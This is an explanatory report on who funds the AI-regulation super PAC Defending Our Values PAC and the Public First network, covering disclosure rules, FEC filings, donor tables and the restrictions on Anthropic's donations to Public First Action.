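# Who funds Defending Our Values PAC and the Public First network

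## The organisations and what each must disclose

Defending Our Values PAC is an American super PAC that backs Republican candidates who favour regulating artificial intelligence. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must report its donors and may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Nearly all of this committee's money comes from Public First Action, a nonprofit that need not name its own donors. The committee's reports therefore name the nonprofit without showing who originally paid for the advertising.

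Two former members of the House of Representatives, Chris Stewart (a Republican from Utah) and Brad Carson (a Democrat from Oklahoma), founded Public First Action in November 2025. They planned one super PAC for each party and aimed to raise $50 million, according to The Hill's account of the launch, quoted in Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*. There are now three super PACs, which Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* lists as Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Stewart leads the Republican committee and Carson the Democratic one, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Carson also heads the nonprofit. Stewart also chairs the AI team that the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think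 tank, launched in October 2025.

The network wants more transparency from AI companies, stronger oversight of them, and what Stewart described to Deseret News (2026) as "reasonable guidelines for AI development". Its founders set it up to counter Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who prefer lighter regulation. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

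The name "Public First" has been used for two different organisations. The founders announced their nonprofit under that name, and Deseret News still used it for the nonprofit in June 2026. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which receives and publishes campaign finance reports, lists the bipartisan super PAC as "Public First". The difference matters because public reports name large donors to the super PAC but generally not donors to the nonprofit.

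### What the registration shows

A group that raises or spends more than $1,000 on federal elections generally has ten days to register with the FEC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024). Defending Our Values PAC registered on 25 November 2025 as committee C00928390.

Defending Our Values PAC's *Statement of Organization* (2026), in the copy filed on 30 January, names M'Liss Hadley as treasurer and keeper of the committee's records. It gives a mailing address and a bank, both in Phoenix, Arizona. It lists Jobs and Democracy PAC under the heading for connected organisations and affiliated committees, and a supplementary page adds Public First. Those two committees have addresses in the same street in Washington.

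A reader can infer from the form that the three super PACs are connected. The form does not name Stewart, Carson or the nonprofit Public First Action. It has no space for donors, who appear only in the committee's later financial reports. Defending Our Values PAC filed the form again on 6 August 2026, with the same treasurer and the same two related committees, and still did not mention Public First Action.

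### What a super PAC must report, and when

Super PACs date from 2010, when two court decisions, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow*, removed the limits on what outside groups could raise and spend on elections independently of candidates. Super PACs pay only for independent expenditures, which are communications that expressly support or oppose a candidate and are not coordinated with any campaign or party. According to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, individuals, corporations, unions and other political committees may give unlimited amounts, but foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations are barred from contributing.

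The committee reports its receipts and spending on Form 3X. It must identify every donor whose gifts total more than $200 in a calendar year, with the date and amount of each gift, under a provision that the federal appeals court in Washington quoted in *Citizens for Responsibility v. FEC* (2020). For an individual, the committee must give a name, mailing address, occupation and employer, while for an organisation the name and address are enough, according to guidance that the FEC (2018) published after an earlier ruling in the same dispute. A nonprofit that gives to a super PAC is therefore listed under its own name. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that super PACs report their donors, but that the original source of the money is not necessarily disclosed.

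Timing is the other limit on what the public learns. In an election year a PAC may report monthly or quarterly. For quarterly filers, the FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports* sets deadlines of 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, each about two weeks after the quarter it covers. The FEC's *General election report notice for quarterly filing PACs and parties (2026)* also requires a report by 22 October from committees that spent on the 3 November general election in the first two weeks of October. The next report covers 15 October to 23 November and is due on 3 December. A donor who gives to a quarterly-filing super PAC on 15 October or later therefore need not be named in its regular reports until 3 December, a month after the vote. Gifts that arrive after 23 November will appear at the end of January 2027.

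A PAC may have to report an independent expenditure within 24 or 48 hours, depending on the expenditure's date and size. A voter could therefore learn within days that Defending Our Values PAC had bought advertising in a primary, but wait weeks or months to see who supplied the money.

### What the nonprofit may keep private

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt "social welfare" organisation. Such groups generally do not have to disclose their contributors' names to the public, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. This exemption does not cover private foundations or political organisations such as PACs.

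Since 2020, a 501(c)(4) has not had to give donors' names even to the IRS in its annual return, according to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a report for Congress (Chung, 2025). It must still report the amount of each substantial contribution, generally $5,000 or more, and keep the donors' names in its own records in case the IRS wants to inspect them.

A 501(c)(4) must list every political organisation it paid, and the amount, in a public part of its annual return. The public can therefore see which super PACs a nonprofit funded and how much it gave each one, even if the nonprofit's own donors remain anonymous.

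Under one exception in election law, a nonprofit that buys candidate advertising itself and spends more than $250 on a given race in a year must file its own report with the FEC, identifying anyone who gave it more than $200 that year for political purposes. The FEC adopted this reading in its 2018 guidance, after a court struck down a narrower rule that let most donors stay anonymous. A nonprofit does not have to file this report if it gives money to a super PAC that buys the advertising. The super PAC then reports the nonprofit as its donor.

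### How much election work a 501(c)(4) may do

To keep this privacy, a 501(c)(4) must operate "exclusively" for social welfare under the tax code, which Treasury regulations interpret as "primarily". Campaigning for or against candidates does not count as social welfare, but the IRS permits some of it if it is not the group's primary activity. Lobbying for legislation does count, so a group may do nothing else.

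No statute or regulation defines "primary" as a percentage. The common reading is that election work must stay below half of spending. Bond Case Briefs' *EO training materials suggest 51 percent threshold for social welfare activity* (2014) describes training materials for IRS staff, released in January 2014 after a freedom-of-information request, that give this reading some support. Nonprofit lawyers are wary of the figure. Nonprofit Law Blog's *501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations* associates spending 49 percent on campaigns with groups that take "an aggressive posture". Chung, who is more cautious still, writes that the test depends on the facts of each case, including staff and volunteer time and the use of buildings and equipment as well as money. The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013 but never finished the rules after receiving a record number of public comments. Congress has since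 barred it from spending money on new ones.

A nonprofit that plans to spend 49 percent of its budget on elections is relying on a convention, and the courts may yet tighten the standard. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that a 501(c)(4) may have no "substantial" purpose outside social welfare, which sounds stricter than the "primarily" test. Chung found little case law on whether the two tests differ in practice for political activity.

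A group that follows the half rule must spend more than a dollar on other work for every dollar it gives to a super PAC. Public First Action does plenty of such work. In July 2026 it announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. The rule also makes donations that cannot go into elections more useful, because spending them on public education lets a nonprofit spend more of its other money on elections.

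The two kinds of spending can be hard to tell apart. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* describes an advertisement in which Public First Action praised Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman, and urged viewers to call him and ask him to stand firm on AI safeguards. Because it did not tell anyone how to vote, it does not necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules, though a viewer might struggle to distinguish it from a campaign advertisement.

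A 501(c)(4) also pays tax on its election spending, but the tax is a weak deterrent. The group owes 21 percent of its election spending or its net investment income, whichever is smaller. A nonprofit that spends donations as they arrive has few investments, so it would owe very little.

### The ban on contractors' money

Federal contractors may not contribute to candidates, parties or political committees, and the FEC's *Federal government contractors (2024)* (2024) confirms that this includes super PACs. The ban also covers gifts "to any person for any political purpose or use", so it applies whichever organisation receives the money. It begins when contract negotiations start or when the government sends out its request for proposals, whichever comes first, so it covers companies that are still bidding for federal work. It lasts until the work is complete or the negotiations end, whichever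 is later.

The ban on contractor contributions is many decades old, and the full federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in July 2015. The FEC (2015) notes in its summary of the case that the ban covers contributions made "either directly or indirectly", so a contractor cannot make an illegal contribution legal by sending it through a nonprofit. A contractor may still pay for a nonprofit's educational work if the money is not used in federal elections. Anthropic, the AI company that is Public First Action's best-known donor, has said that it put a restriction of that kind on its gift.

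Enforcement of this rule is limited. Norton and Jacobs (2017), in *Federal Government Contractor Fined for Super PAC Contribution*, report that the FEC did not fine a contractor for giving to a super PAC until 2017, when it penalised one for contributing $200,000 during the 2016 presidential race. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *Guarding Against Pay-to-Play in Federal Contracts*, the agency does not search campaign reports for illegal gifts by contractors and relies on outside watchdogs to find them and file complaints. Watchdogs have more difficulty doing this when the money passes through a nonprofit, because they have no list of its donors to check.

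The ban binds the company and leaves its people free. Shareholders, officers and employees of a contractor may all give from their own money.

### One gift by two routes

Suppose that in August 2026 Jane Roe, a fictional software engineer with no federal contract, wants to use $100,000 to help Republicans who support AI regulation.

If Jane Roe gives $100,000 directly to Defending Our Values PAC, the committee must include her in its October report. Anyone can then see on the FEC's website her name, mailing address, occupation and employer, along with the amount and date of her gift. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money directly to a super PAC that promotes AI safeguards, which is how Baeza Garcia (2026) could report the gift in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

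Now suppose Roe gives the $100,000 to Public First Action for its general purposes, with no instructions, and two weeks later the nonprofit gives $100,000 to Defending Our Values PAC. The PAC's October report lists the same sum but names Public First Action as the donor. The nonprofit's annual return will later show the $100,000 payment to the super PAC and, separately, a $100,000 contribution without Roe's name, which the nonprofit keeps in its own files.

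Real transfers are harder to trace than this one. A nonprofit can pool many gifts and pass on a round sum that matches none of them, so an outsider who had the figures for both the gifts and the transfer still could not tell which gifts funded it. Roe herself might not know whether her $100,000 paid for a candidate's advertising or an opinion poll.

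## What the FEC filings show

Defending Our Values PAC raised $8.41 million between its registration in November 2025 and 30 September 2026. About 94 percent came from Public First Action, and almost all of the rest from Public First PAC and five individuals. These figures come from *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), part of a campaign finance tracker run by Transformer, a publication that covers AI and politics.

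| Donor | Amount | Share of receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | about $7.94 million | 94% |
| Public First PAC | $300,000 | 3.6% |
| Jan Leike (Anthropic) | $100,000 | 1.2% |
| Todor Markov (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | $50,000 | 0.6% |
| Donovan Liam (self-employed) | $5,000 | under 0.1% |
| Peter Lofgren (Anthropic) | $5,000 | under 0.1% |
| Matthew Fisher (Adobe) | $1,000 | under 0.1% |
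| Total | $8.41 million | |

The rows add up to about $10,000 less than the total. The difference may be a $10,000 entry for WFW Action Fund, which the separate tracker Citation Needed lists as a donor to the network.

The committee had spent $7.77 million by the end of September and had $632,871 left. On 1 December, Transformer's tracker still showed no receipts after 30 September, and the committee's post-election report was due on 3 December. This gap in the data probably matters little to the overall picture. Independent expenditures, which PACs report much faster than donations, totalled $7.88 million on 1 December, and the September balance could probably have covered the committee's autumn spending.

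### When the money arrived

Defending Our Values PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), a Form 3X filed on 11 June ahead of Utah's primary, covers the week from 28 May to 3 June. The committee received no money that week and spent $344,792.50, all of it on mailers and television production supporting candidates John Cowan in Georgia and Celeste Maloy in Utah. It ended the week with $483,850.63, enough for about ten more days at the same rate.

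The form also shows that from the start of 2026 through 3 June, the committee received $161,000 from individuals, $300,000 from other PACs and $4,866,483.90 that matches the nonprofit's payments. The nonprofit had given another $50,000 on 24 December 2025, which brings the total since the committee's founding to $5.38 million.

Over the next four months the total grew by about $3 million. The amounts from the five individuals and from Public First PAC did not change, so nearly all of the growth came from Public First Action.

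The nonprofit had paid the earlier money in a few large instalments. Citation Needed lists the dates of the nonprofit's payments to the Republican and Democratic committees together, but the payments can be separated because only one combination adds up to the $2.65 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC received from the nonprofit early on. That leaves $350,000 on 17 February, $1.5 million on 23 or 24 February and $3 million on 16 April for Defending Our Values PAC, plus about $16,000 that the list does not account for. The April payment was more than double the roughly $1.3 million the committee had at the end of March, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

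### A line labelled for dividends and interest

Defending Our Values PAC reported the $4.87 million on line 17 of Form 3X, "Other Federal Receipts (Dividends, Interest, etc.)", rather than under contributions. So its June report shows total contributions of $461,000 but total receipts of $5,327,483.90.

Public First PAC did the same with the $1 million it received from the nonprofit. The same treasurer, M'Liss Hadley, signed both reports.

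It is not obvious why the money belongs on that line. Line 11(a) covers contributions from "Individuals/Persons Other Than Political Committees", and election law generally counts organisations as persons, so a nonprofit's gift might be expected there. The nonprofit's first $50,000 seems to have been reported on line 11(a), because Defending Our Values PAC's totals for the whole election cycle show $211,000 from individuals, exactly $50,000 more than the five named people gave. If so, the committee has reported the same donor's money in two different ways. The form doesn't make clear which is correct, because its description of the other line gives dividends and interest as examples, followed by an undefined "etc."

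There may be a mundane explanation. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information (RFAI)* (2026), a letter to the FEC dated 5 August, blames the agency's filing software for two oddities in that committee's accounts. In one case the committee had received production services for an advertisement as a gift in kind. The software recorded them as a contribution and an operating cost, and left them out of the quarterly report's list of independent expenditures. The letter does not discuss line 17, and Jobs and Democracy PAC has a different treasurer. But it is a reason not to read much intent into the line on which an item appears. (The FEC had also questioned the timing of some of the committee's 48-hour spending reports. The committee acknowledged the concern and said it had strengthened its procedures.)

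Whichever line the filing uses, the FEC's records name Public First Action as the donor, and its money counts towards total receipts.

### The named donors to Public First PAC

Individuals have given far more to the bipartisan Public First PAC than to the Republican committee. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers April to June, lists eight large donors. A ninth, Michael Cohen, gave $500,000 in the first quarter. Cohen is an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and was for a time the network's largest disclosed individual donor, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

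| Donor | Employer | Amount | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Cohen | University of California | $500,000 | First quarter |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $1,000,000 | 4 May |
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | $999,900 | 8 June |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $400,000 | 8 June |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | $250,000 | 10 June |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | $250,000 | 10 June |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | $500,000 | 11 June |
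| Dillon Bowen | OpenAI | $5,000 | 13 June |
| Adam Jermyn | Anthropic | $5,000 | 22 June |

Lofgren must have given another $100 earlier, which explains the odd figure. The report puts his total for the year at exactly $1 million, and the committee doesn't have to list a contribution that small separately.

Six of the nine work at Anthropic, and together they gave $3,154,900, which is 81 percent of what Public First PAC raised from individuals and 64 percent of its total. These are personal gifts, separate from the company's own donations to the nonprofit. Anthropic's staff gave much less directly to Defending Our Values PAC. Leike and Lofgren gave it a combined $105,000, a little over 1 percent of its receipts.

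Most of the money from individuals came between 8 and 11 June, when five people gave $2.4 million. On 12 June, Public First PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic committee. That committee was then spending heavily on Alex Bores, a candidate for a House seat in New York, who lost the primary to Micah Lasher. Bores accounts for $15.03 million of the committee's $18.49 million in independent expenditures, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026).

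### Where Dario Amodei's $1 million went

Public First PAC passes money to both of the other super PACs, so a gift to it could support candidates of either party. The dates show that Amodei's gift could not have reached the Republican committee, at least up to the end of September.

Public First PAC has made only one recorded transfer to Defending Our Values PAC, of $300,000. The transfer took place on 11 February, almost three months before Amodei gave his $1 million on 4 May. After his gift, the PAC sent money only to Jobs and Democracy PAC:

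- $750,000 on 22 May
- $150,000 on 26 May
- $400,000 on 3 June
- $2 million on 12 June

Public First PAC began April with $445,842 and received no large gift other than Amodei's until 8 June. By then it had sent $1.3 million to the Democratic committee. Even if it used its entire opening balance first, more than $850,000 of that must have come from Amodei.

According to Transformer, Public First PAC's balance fell by only about $15,000 between the end of June and the end of September, and its receipts barely changed. Those figures rule out another sizable transfer in the third quarter.

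The timing also fits a gift meant for the New York race. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* notes that Amodei gave at a pivotal point in the race, in which Jobs and Democracy PAC and a rival super PAC, Think Big, were each spending millions. However, the filings do not record Amodei's intent, and donors to a bipartisan PAC do not necessarily choose which party's candidates it helps.

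The gift may still have helped Republicans indirectly. Money that Jobs and Democracy PAC received from Public First PAC reduced what it needed from the nonprofit, which could then send more to Defending Our Values PAC. The nonprofit sent the Republican committee about $3 million after 3 June. Campaign finance reports don't show whether it would have sent less without Amodei's gift.

The same method traces the $300,000 to Cohen. Public First PAC started the year with no money. In the first quarter it received $500,000 from Cohen, $1 million from the nonprofit and $300 in small gifts. The nonprofit's money did not arrive until 24 February, so on 11 February only Cohen's gift was large enough to cover the transfer. Together, Cohen and the five named direct donors supplied $461,000 of Defending Our Values PAC's money, or about 5.5 percent.

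### Transfers across the network

Public First Action gave about $24.3 million to the three super PACs up to 30 September. Nearly two-thirds of that went to the Democratic committee, including almost $10 million in the second-quarter reporting period, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The figures below, in millions of dollars, combine the three committees' donor lists.

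| Source of money | Defending Our Values PAC | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First PAC | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | 7.94 | 15.40 | 1.00 | 24.34 |
| Public First PAC | 0.30 | 4.05 | – | 4.35 |
| Individuals | 0.16 | 0.24 | 3.91 | 4.31 |
| Refunds and other items | 0.01 | 1.05 | – | 1.06 |
| Total receipts | 8.41 | 20.74 | 4.91 | 34.06 |

The $34.06 million overstates what the network's super PACs raised, because it counts some money twice. For example, Amodei gave $1 million to Public First PAC, which passed most of it to Jobs and Democracy PAC, so that money is included in both committees' receipts. Subtracting the $4.35 million that Public First PAC sent to the other two super PACs leaves $29.71 million.

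Another $1 million or so in receipts was probably refunds rather than donations. Jobs and Democracy PAC reported $979,408 from Bryson Gillette, the firm that handles its advertising. The PAC told the FEC that the firm had fully refunded one payment for digital advertising, and vendor refunds count toward total receipts on Form 3X. Without the refunds and other small items, new money from donors comes to about $28.65 million. Public First Action supplied 85 percent of that, and Anthropic employees, giving to all three committees in their own names, supplied about 12 percent.

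Spending totals also include transfers between the committees. Public First PAC had spent $4.42 million by the end of June, but $4.34 million of that was transfers to the other two committees. It had made no independent expenditures by 2 December.

Public First Action also sent $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC outside the network, to support Manny Rutinel, a House candidate in Colorado. Neither group disclosed the arrangement before Rutinel won his primary, according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*. The transfer does not appear in the reports of the network's own three committees. It brings the nonprofit's known payments to super PACs to about $26.3 million.

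### Why public trackers give different totals

Citation Needed lists $12.9 million in combined receipts for the three committees, while Transformer's pages add up to $34.06 million. Citation Needed also lists $23.3 million in spending. Committees cannot spend almost twice what they have raised unless they borrow or leave large bills unpaid, so Citation Needed's receipts figure is almost certainly incomplete.

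Citation Needed's tracker evidently counts receipts reported on line 17, so their omission probably doesn't explain the discrepancy. These receipts include the $4.87 million that Defending Our Values PAC reported by June and the $1 million that Public First PAC reported. A tracker that counted only contributions would miss most of the nonprofit's money and show little more than $500,000 for Defending Our Values PAC, but Citation Needed shows $5.1 million.

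Transformer and Citation Needed both list $4.9 million for Public First PAC. For the other two committees, three subtractions from Transformer's totals give figures very close to Citation Needed's (again in millions of dollars).

| | Defending Our Values PAC | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's total | 8.41 | 20.74 |
| Transfers from Public First PAC | −0.30 | −4.05 |
| Later payments from Public First Action | −3.02 | −12.75 |
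| Refunds and other items | −0.01 | −1.05 |
| Remainder | 5.08 | 2.89 |
| Citation Needed's total | 5.1 | 2.9 |

Citation Needed sensibly leaves out transfers between sister committees to avoid double counting. But it also omits $15.8 million of Public First Action's later payments, which makes the network look much less dependent on the nonprofit than it is. Its list of the nonprofit's payments to the two committees stops on 16 April, but its figures for Public First PAC include gifts from late June, so it did not stop updating altogether in the spring. The reason for the omission is unclear, but Citation Needed may have loaded some committees' reports and not others.

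Transformer's totals are more complete, but its pages also have gaps. Its list of Public First PAC's transfers to other committees shows only the $2 million payment of 12 June, while the PAC's own Form 3X report itemises three more in the same quarter. The Form 3X is the safer source for the size and date of a particular transfer.

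## Anthropic's two donations and the limits on their use

Anthropic is connected to Defending Our Values PAC through Public First Action, to which it gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Transformer's list of donors to the PAC includes two Anthropic employees but not the company itself. Most public information about the company's two gifts comes from its own statements.

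### The February announcement

Anthropic (2026) announced the first $20 million on 12 February. It argued that people were adopting AI faster than any earlier technology while the United States had no federal framework for it. It cited a poll in which 69 percent of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and complained that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations" on the other side of the debate.

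The company named four policies that it wanted the nonprofit to promote:

- transparency rules for developers of the most powerful models
- a federal framework that would leave state laws in place unless Congress enacted something stronger
- export controls on AI chips
- regulation aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks

Anthropic said these policies were not for its own benefit because they would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. It described Public First Action as a 501(c)(4) that would support public education about AI. It did not mention super PACs or say whether the nonprofit could spend the money on elections.

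Many reporters assumed that Anthropic's money could be used to back candidates. Reuters's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the company would spend the money to back candidates, and attributed this to a company statement that contained no such promise. Birnbaum's Bloomberg story, *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, was more careful than its headline. It reported that the money was going to an advocacy group, which was backing candidates. A week later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that the network's Democratic committee was spending $450,000 to help Alex Bores, and described the committee as "backed by Anthropic".

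### How the restriction became public

In April an Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that the company had barred the nonprofit from using its donation "to influence federal elections". The spokesperson said the donation was only for educating the public about AI policy and promoting responsible AI. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had disclosed the restriction in the two months since the announcement, and Transformer acknowledged making the same assumption as other outlets.

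The disclosure came after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. That ban does not cover purely educational work. The restriction therefore gives Anthropic a defence even if it held or was seeking a federal contract in February, provided that Public First Action obeyed the restriction.

The ban may not have been Anthropic's only reason, or its reason at all, because the company also has commercial grounds for keeping its money out of campaigns. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, which describes a company to investors before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a passage from the filing in which Anthropic warned that its engagement with policymakers could provoke "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". In the same passage, the company said that it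 had engaged in politics through "contributions, advocacy, or support of political organizations". That description is broad enough to cover its gifts to Public First Action, but it doesn't show whether any of the money helped candidates.

Anthropic's own account is the only evidence that the restriction dates to February. The company did not publish the gift agreement with either of its statements. When Transformer asked Public First Action what share of its contributions it could spend on elections, the group's spokesperson did not answer.

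### The wording in April and in July

Anthropic announced a second $20 million donation on 21 July, bringing its total to $40 million. Three weeks earlier, a person familiar with the matter had told Axios that the company had given nothing since February.

Anthropic's stated reason was that its models had become more dangerous in the wrong hands. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. The company now thought transparency rules were not enough. It wanted governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine them for unsafe practices and, if necessary, block the release of a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophe.

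This time Anthropic (2026) included the restriction in the announcement. It said both donations were exclusively for Public First Action's "public education and policy mission" and that the nonprofit could not use either to influence the election of "any candidate for federal, state, or local office".

The April statement covered only federal elections, as does the contractor ban. The spokesperson may have mentioned only the part of the restriction that answered Transformer's question, or Anthropic and the nonprofit may have tightened the terms later and applied them to whatever remained of the February money. The two statements fit either explanation, but the difference would matter if the nonprofit had already spent some of Anthropic's money on a state race.

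In June, two months after Transformer's article, an NPR story on the New York race, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), still described Anthropic as backing super PACs. Press coverage became more accurate in July, when Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) called Public First Action a lobbying organisation and quoted the restriction, which Axios also reported. The older description persisted in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), published in late September, which includes Anthropic among donors who together gave more than $180 million in "an open effort to elect candidates".

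### Who paid for the Blackburn advertisements

In February, on the day Anthropic announced its first gift, Public First Action launched advertising in support of Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who was running for governor. Because a governor's race is not a federal election, the nonprofit could have used Anthropic's money under the April wording even for an open appeal to vote for her.

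Birnbaum and Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) both report that Public First Action ran the Blackburn advertisements itself, and that Defending Our Values PAC ran a separate campaign for Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska running for re-election. The nonprofit presumably paid for the Blackburn advertisements from its own account, but the record does not show whose donations it used. It did not disclose their cost, and at the time it had not disclosed how much it had raised from anyone other than Anthropic. FEC reports are little help because they cover only federal races.

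The July wording would forbid using Anthropic's money for the advertisements if their purpose was to help Blackburn become governor, but that purpose is debatable. According to Axios, the first advertisement supported two of her bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act, which would make it advocacy for legislation. Birnbaum described the campaign as support for Blackburn herself, with a focus on her work on children's safety online. Such advertising can do both, since a voter who likes the bills may come to like Blackburn.

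### What restricted money can buy

Under Anthropic's restriction, Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), can still spend the money on polling, research, lobbying and issue advertising. Issue ads address a political topic but contain no appeal to vote for a candidate.

Some issue advertising comes close to campaigning. In one advertisement, Public First Action urged viewers to call Josh Gottheimer and told them that "New Jersey needs leaders like" him. The advertisement may well still count as education under the tax rules.

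Anthropic's restriction might be stricter than the tax rules. It forbids using the money to "influence" an election, which in ordinary English an advertisement can do without mentioning the election. Praise for Gottheimer in an election year, for example, may have helped him. The restriction may or may not rule out such an advertisement, depending on how the gift agreement defines "influence". No source says that Anthropic's money paid for the Gottheimer advertisement.

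Public First Action's $15 million campaign aimed at conservatives raises the same difficulty. The nonprofit announced it on 17 July, four days before Anthropic's second gift, and began with more than $7 million in advertising featuring four Republican members of Congress: Byron Donalds, Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* described the campaign as support for lawmakers who had backed AI safeguards, but a summary published with the article described the aim as persuading conservatives to support the safeguards.

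The choice of politicians fits both descriptions. Cotton's and Moody's Senate seats were on the ballot in November, but Hawley's was not. Donalds makes more sense as a messenger whom conservative viewers already trusted than as an ally Public First Action wanted to elect, because he was running for governor of Florida with $5 million in support from Leading the Future, the network's rival.

No source confirms that Anthropic paid for this campaign, though the timing and size of its July donation suggest it may have. Public First Action also had other donors.

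It is also unclear whether the limits allow work on candidates' positions. In February the nonprofit said it would send a questionnaire to candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general, asking about transparency, child protection, jobs, national security and whistleblowers. The answers would inform voters if published, and could also help the network's super PACs decide whom to support.

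### Whether Anthropic funds Defending Our Values PAC

There is no evidence that Anthropic's money funds Defending Our Values PAC. The company's absence from the committee's donor list proves little, because the list would look the same if Public First Action had passed Anthropic's money on. The restriction on Anthropic's donations is stronger evidence that the company didn't fund the committee. If Public First Action has obeyed it, none of the roughly $7.94 million that the nonprofit sent to the committee came from Anthropic. Outsiders can't check this, but the nonprofit would have had a strong reason to comply, because it could otherwise have lost its best-known donor and, if Anthropic was a contractor, exposed both of them to legal trouble.

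Critics can still argue that a restricted gift frees other money. Suppose Public First Action had planned to spend $15 million of its general funds on public education, and Anthropic's gift then covered the cost. The nonprofit could send that $15 million to its super PACs instead, so a campaign would have more money because of the gift even though none of Anthropic's dollars reached it. The argument doesn't apply to whatever part of the gift funded projects the nonprofit would not otherwise have undertaken. Public First Action began only three months before the February gift, so it had little established spending for Anthropic to replace.

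The tax rule also supports the argument. If the nonprofit followed the half rule and spent all of Anthropic's $40 million on education in a single year, it could spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections.

That sum is how much election spending the gifts could make room for. They would add less than that, because the nonprofit could have spent nearly half of the other donors' money on elections without Anthropic's gifts. The table below illustrates this with an invented figure of $40 million from those donors.

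| | Without Anthropic | With Anthropic's $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| Other donors' gifts | $40 million | $40 million |
| Total spending | $40 million | $80 million |
| Most it could spend on elections | just under $20 million | just under $40 million |
| Other donors' money needed for education | just over $20 million | almost none |

In this example Anthropic's gifts raise the ceiling by about $20 million, half of what the company gave. The gain would be smaller if other donors gave less than $40 million, but no larger if they gave more. Because Anthropic's money pays for education, other donors who want to help candidates could have nearly all of each dollar go toward that, compared with less than half without Anthropic's gifts.

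It is less clear that Public First Action has needed the extra room. Its known payments to super PACs totaled about $26.3 million by the end of September. The group said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, and Anthropic had given $20 million by then. If that figure is right, other donors had given more than $60 million, and the super PACs received less than half that amount. The group could have made the same payments without Anthropic's gifts and still passed the tax test, as long as it spent the rest on other work.

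Anthropic's name may have helped the network too. Transformer argued that the apparent backing of a fast-growing AI company made the network look like a credible rival to Leading the Future. That backing might have drawn in other donors and reassured politicians that supporting regulation would not leave them undefended. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, and it would not make Anthropic a funder of the Republican committee. The evidence shows at most that Anthropic funds the nonprofit that funds the committee, on terms that forbid using its money for elections.

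### Staff money and AnthroPAC

Anthropic's restriction applies only to the company's donations. Its employees have given their own money to the network's super PACs, including $105,000 to Defending Our Values PAC, and the PACs may use all of that money to benefit candidates.

Anthropic also has its own PAC, AnthroPAC, which registered with the FEC on 3 April 2026, less than two weeks before Transformer reported the restriction. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that it relies on voluntary contributions from employees, who may each give up to $5,000 a year. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* reported that the company does not contribute and that a bipartisan board oversees the committee. Unlike a super PAC, AnthroPAC may give money directly to candidates.

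AnthroPAC had raised $403,937 by 14 October, about 1 percent of what Anthropic gave Public First Action, according to Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026). It gave to both parties, with $15,000 going to each of their four House and Senate campaign committees.

None of AnthroPAC's listed payments went to Public First Action or its super PACs. The committee's gifts to candidates ($198,250) and transfers to other PACs ($123,500) add up to within $100 of everything it had spent, so the list can't be missing a payment larger than that.

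AnthroPAC and the network have some politicians in common. AnthroPAC gave $2,000 to Ricketts, on whom Defending Our Values PAC had spent roughly $250,000 by mid-April, according to Axios. It also gave $2,500 to Cotton and $2,000 to Moody, who both appeared in the nonprofit's July advertising. At least one donor, Jan Leike, has given to both PACs. He gave the maximum of $5,000 to AnthroPAC and $100,000 to Defending Our Values PAC, which has no maximum.

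## The donors who are not named

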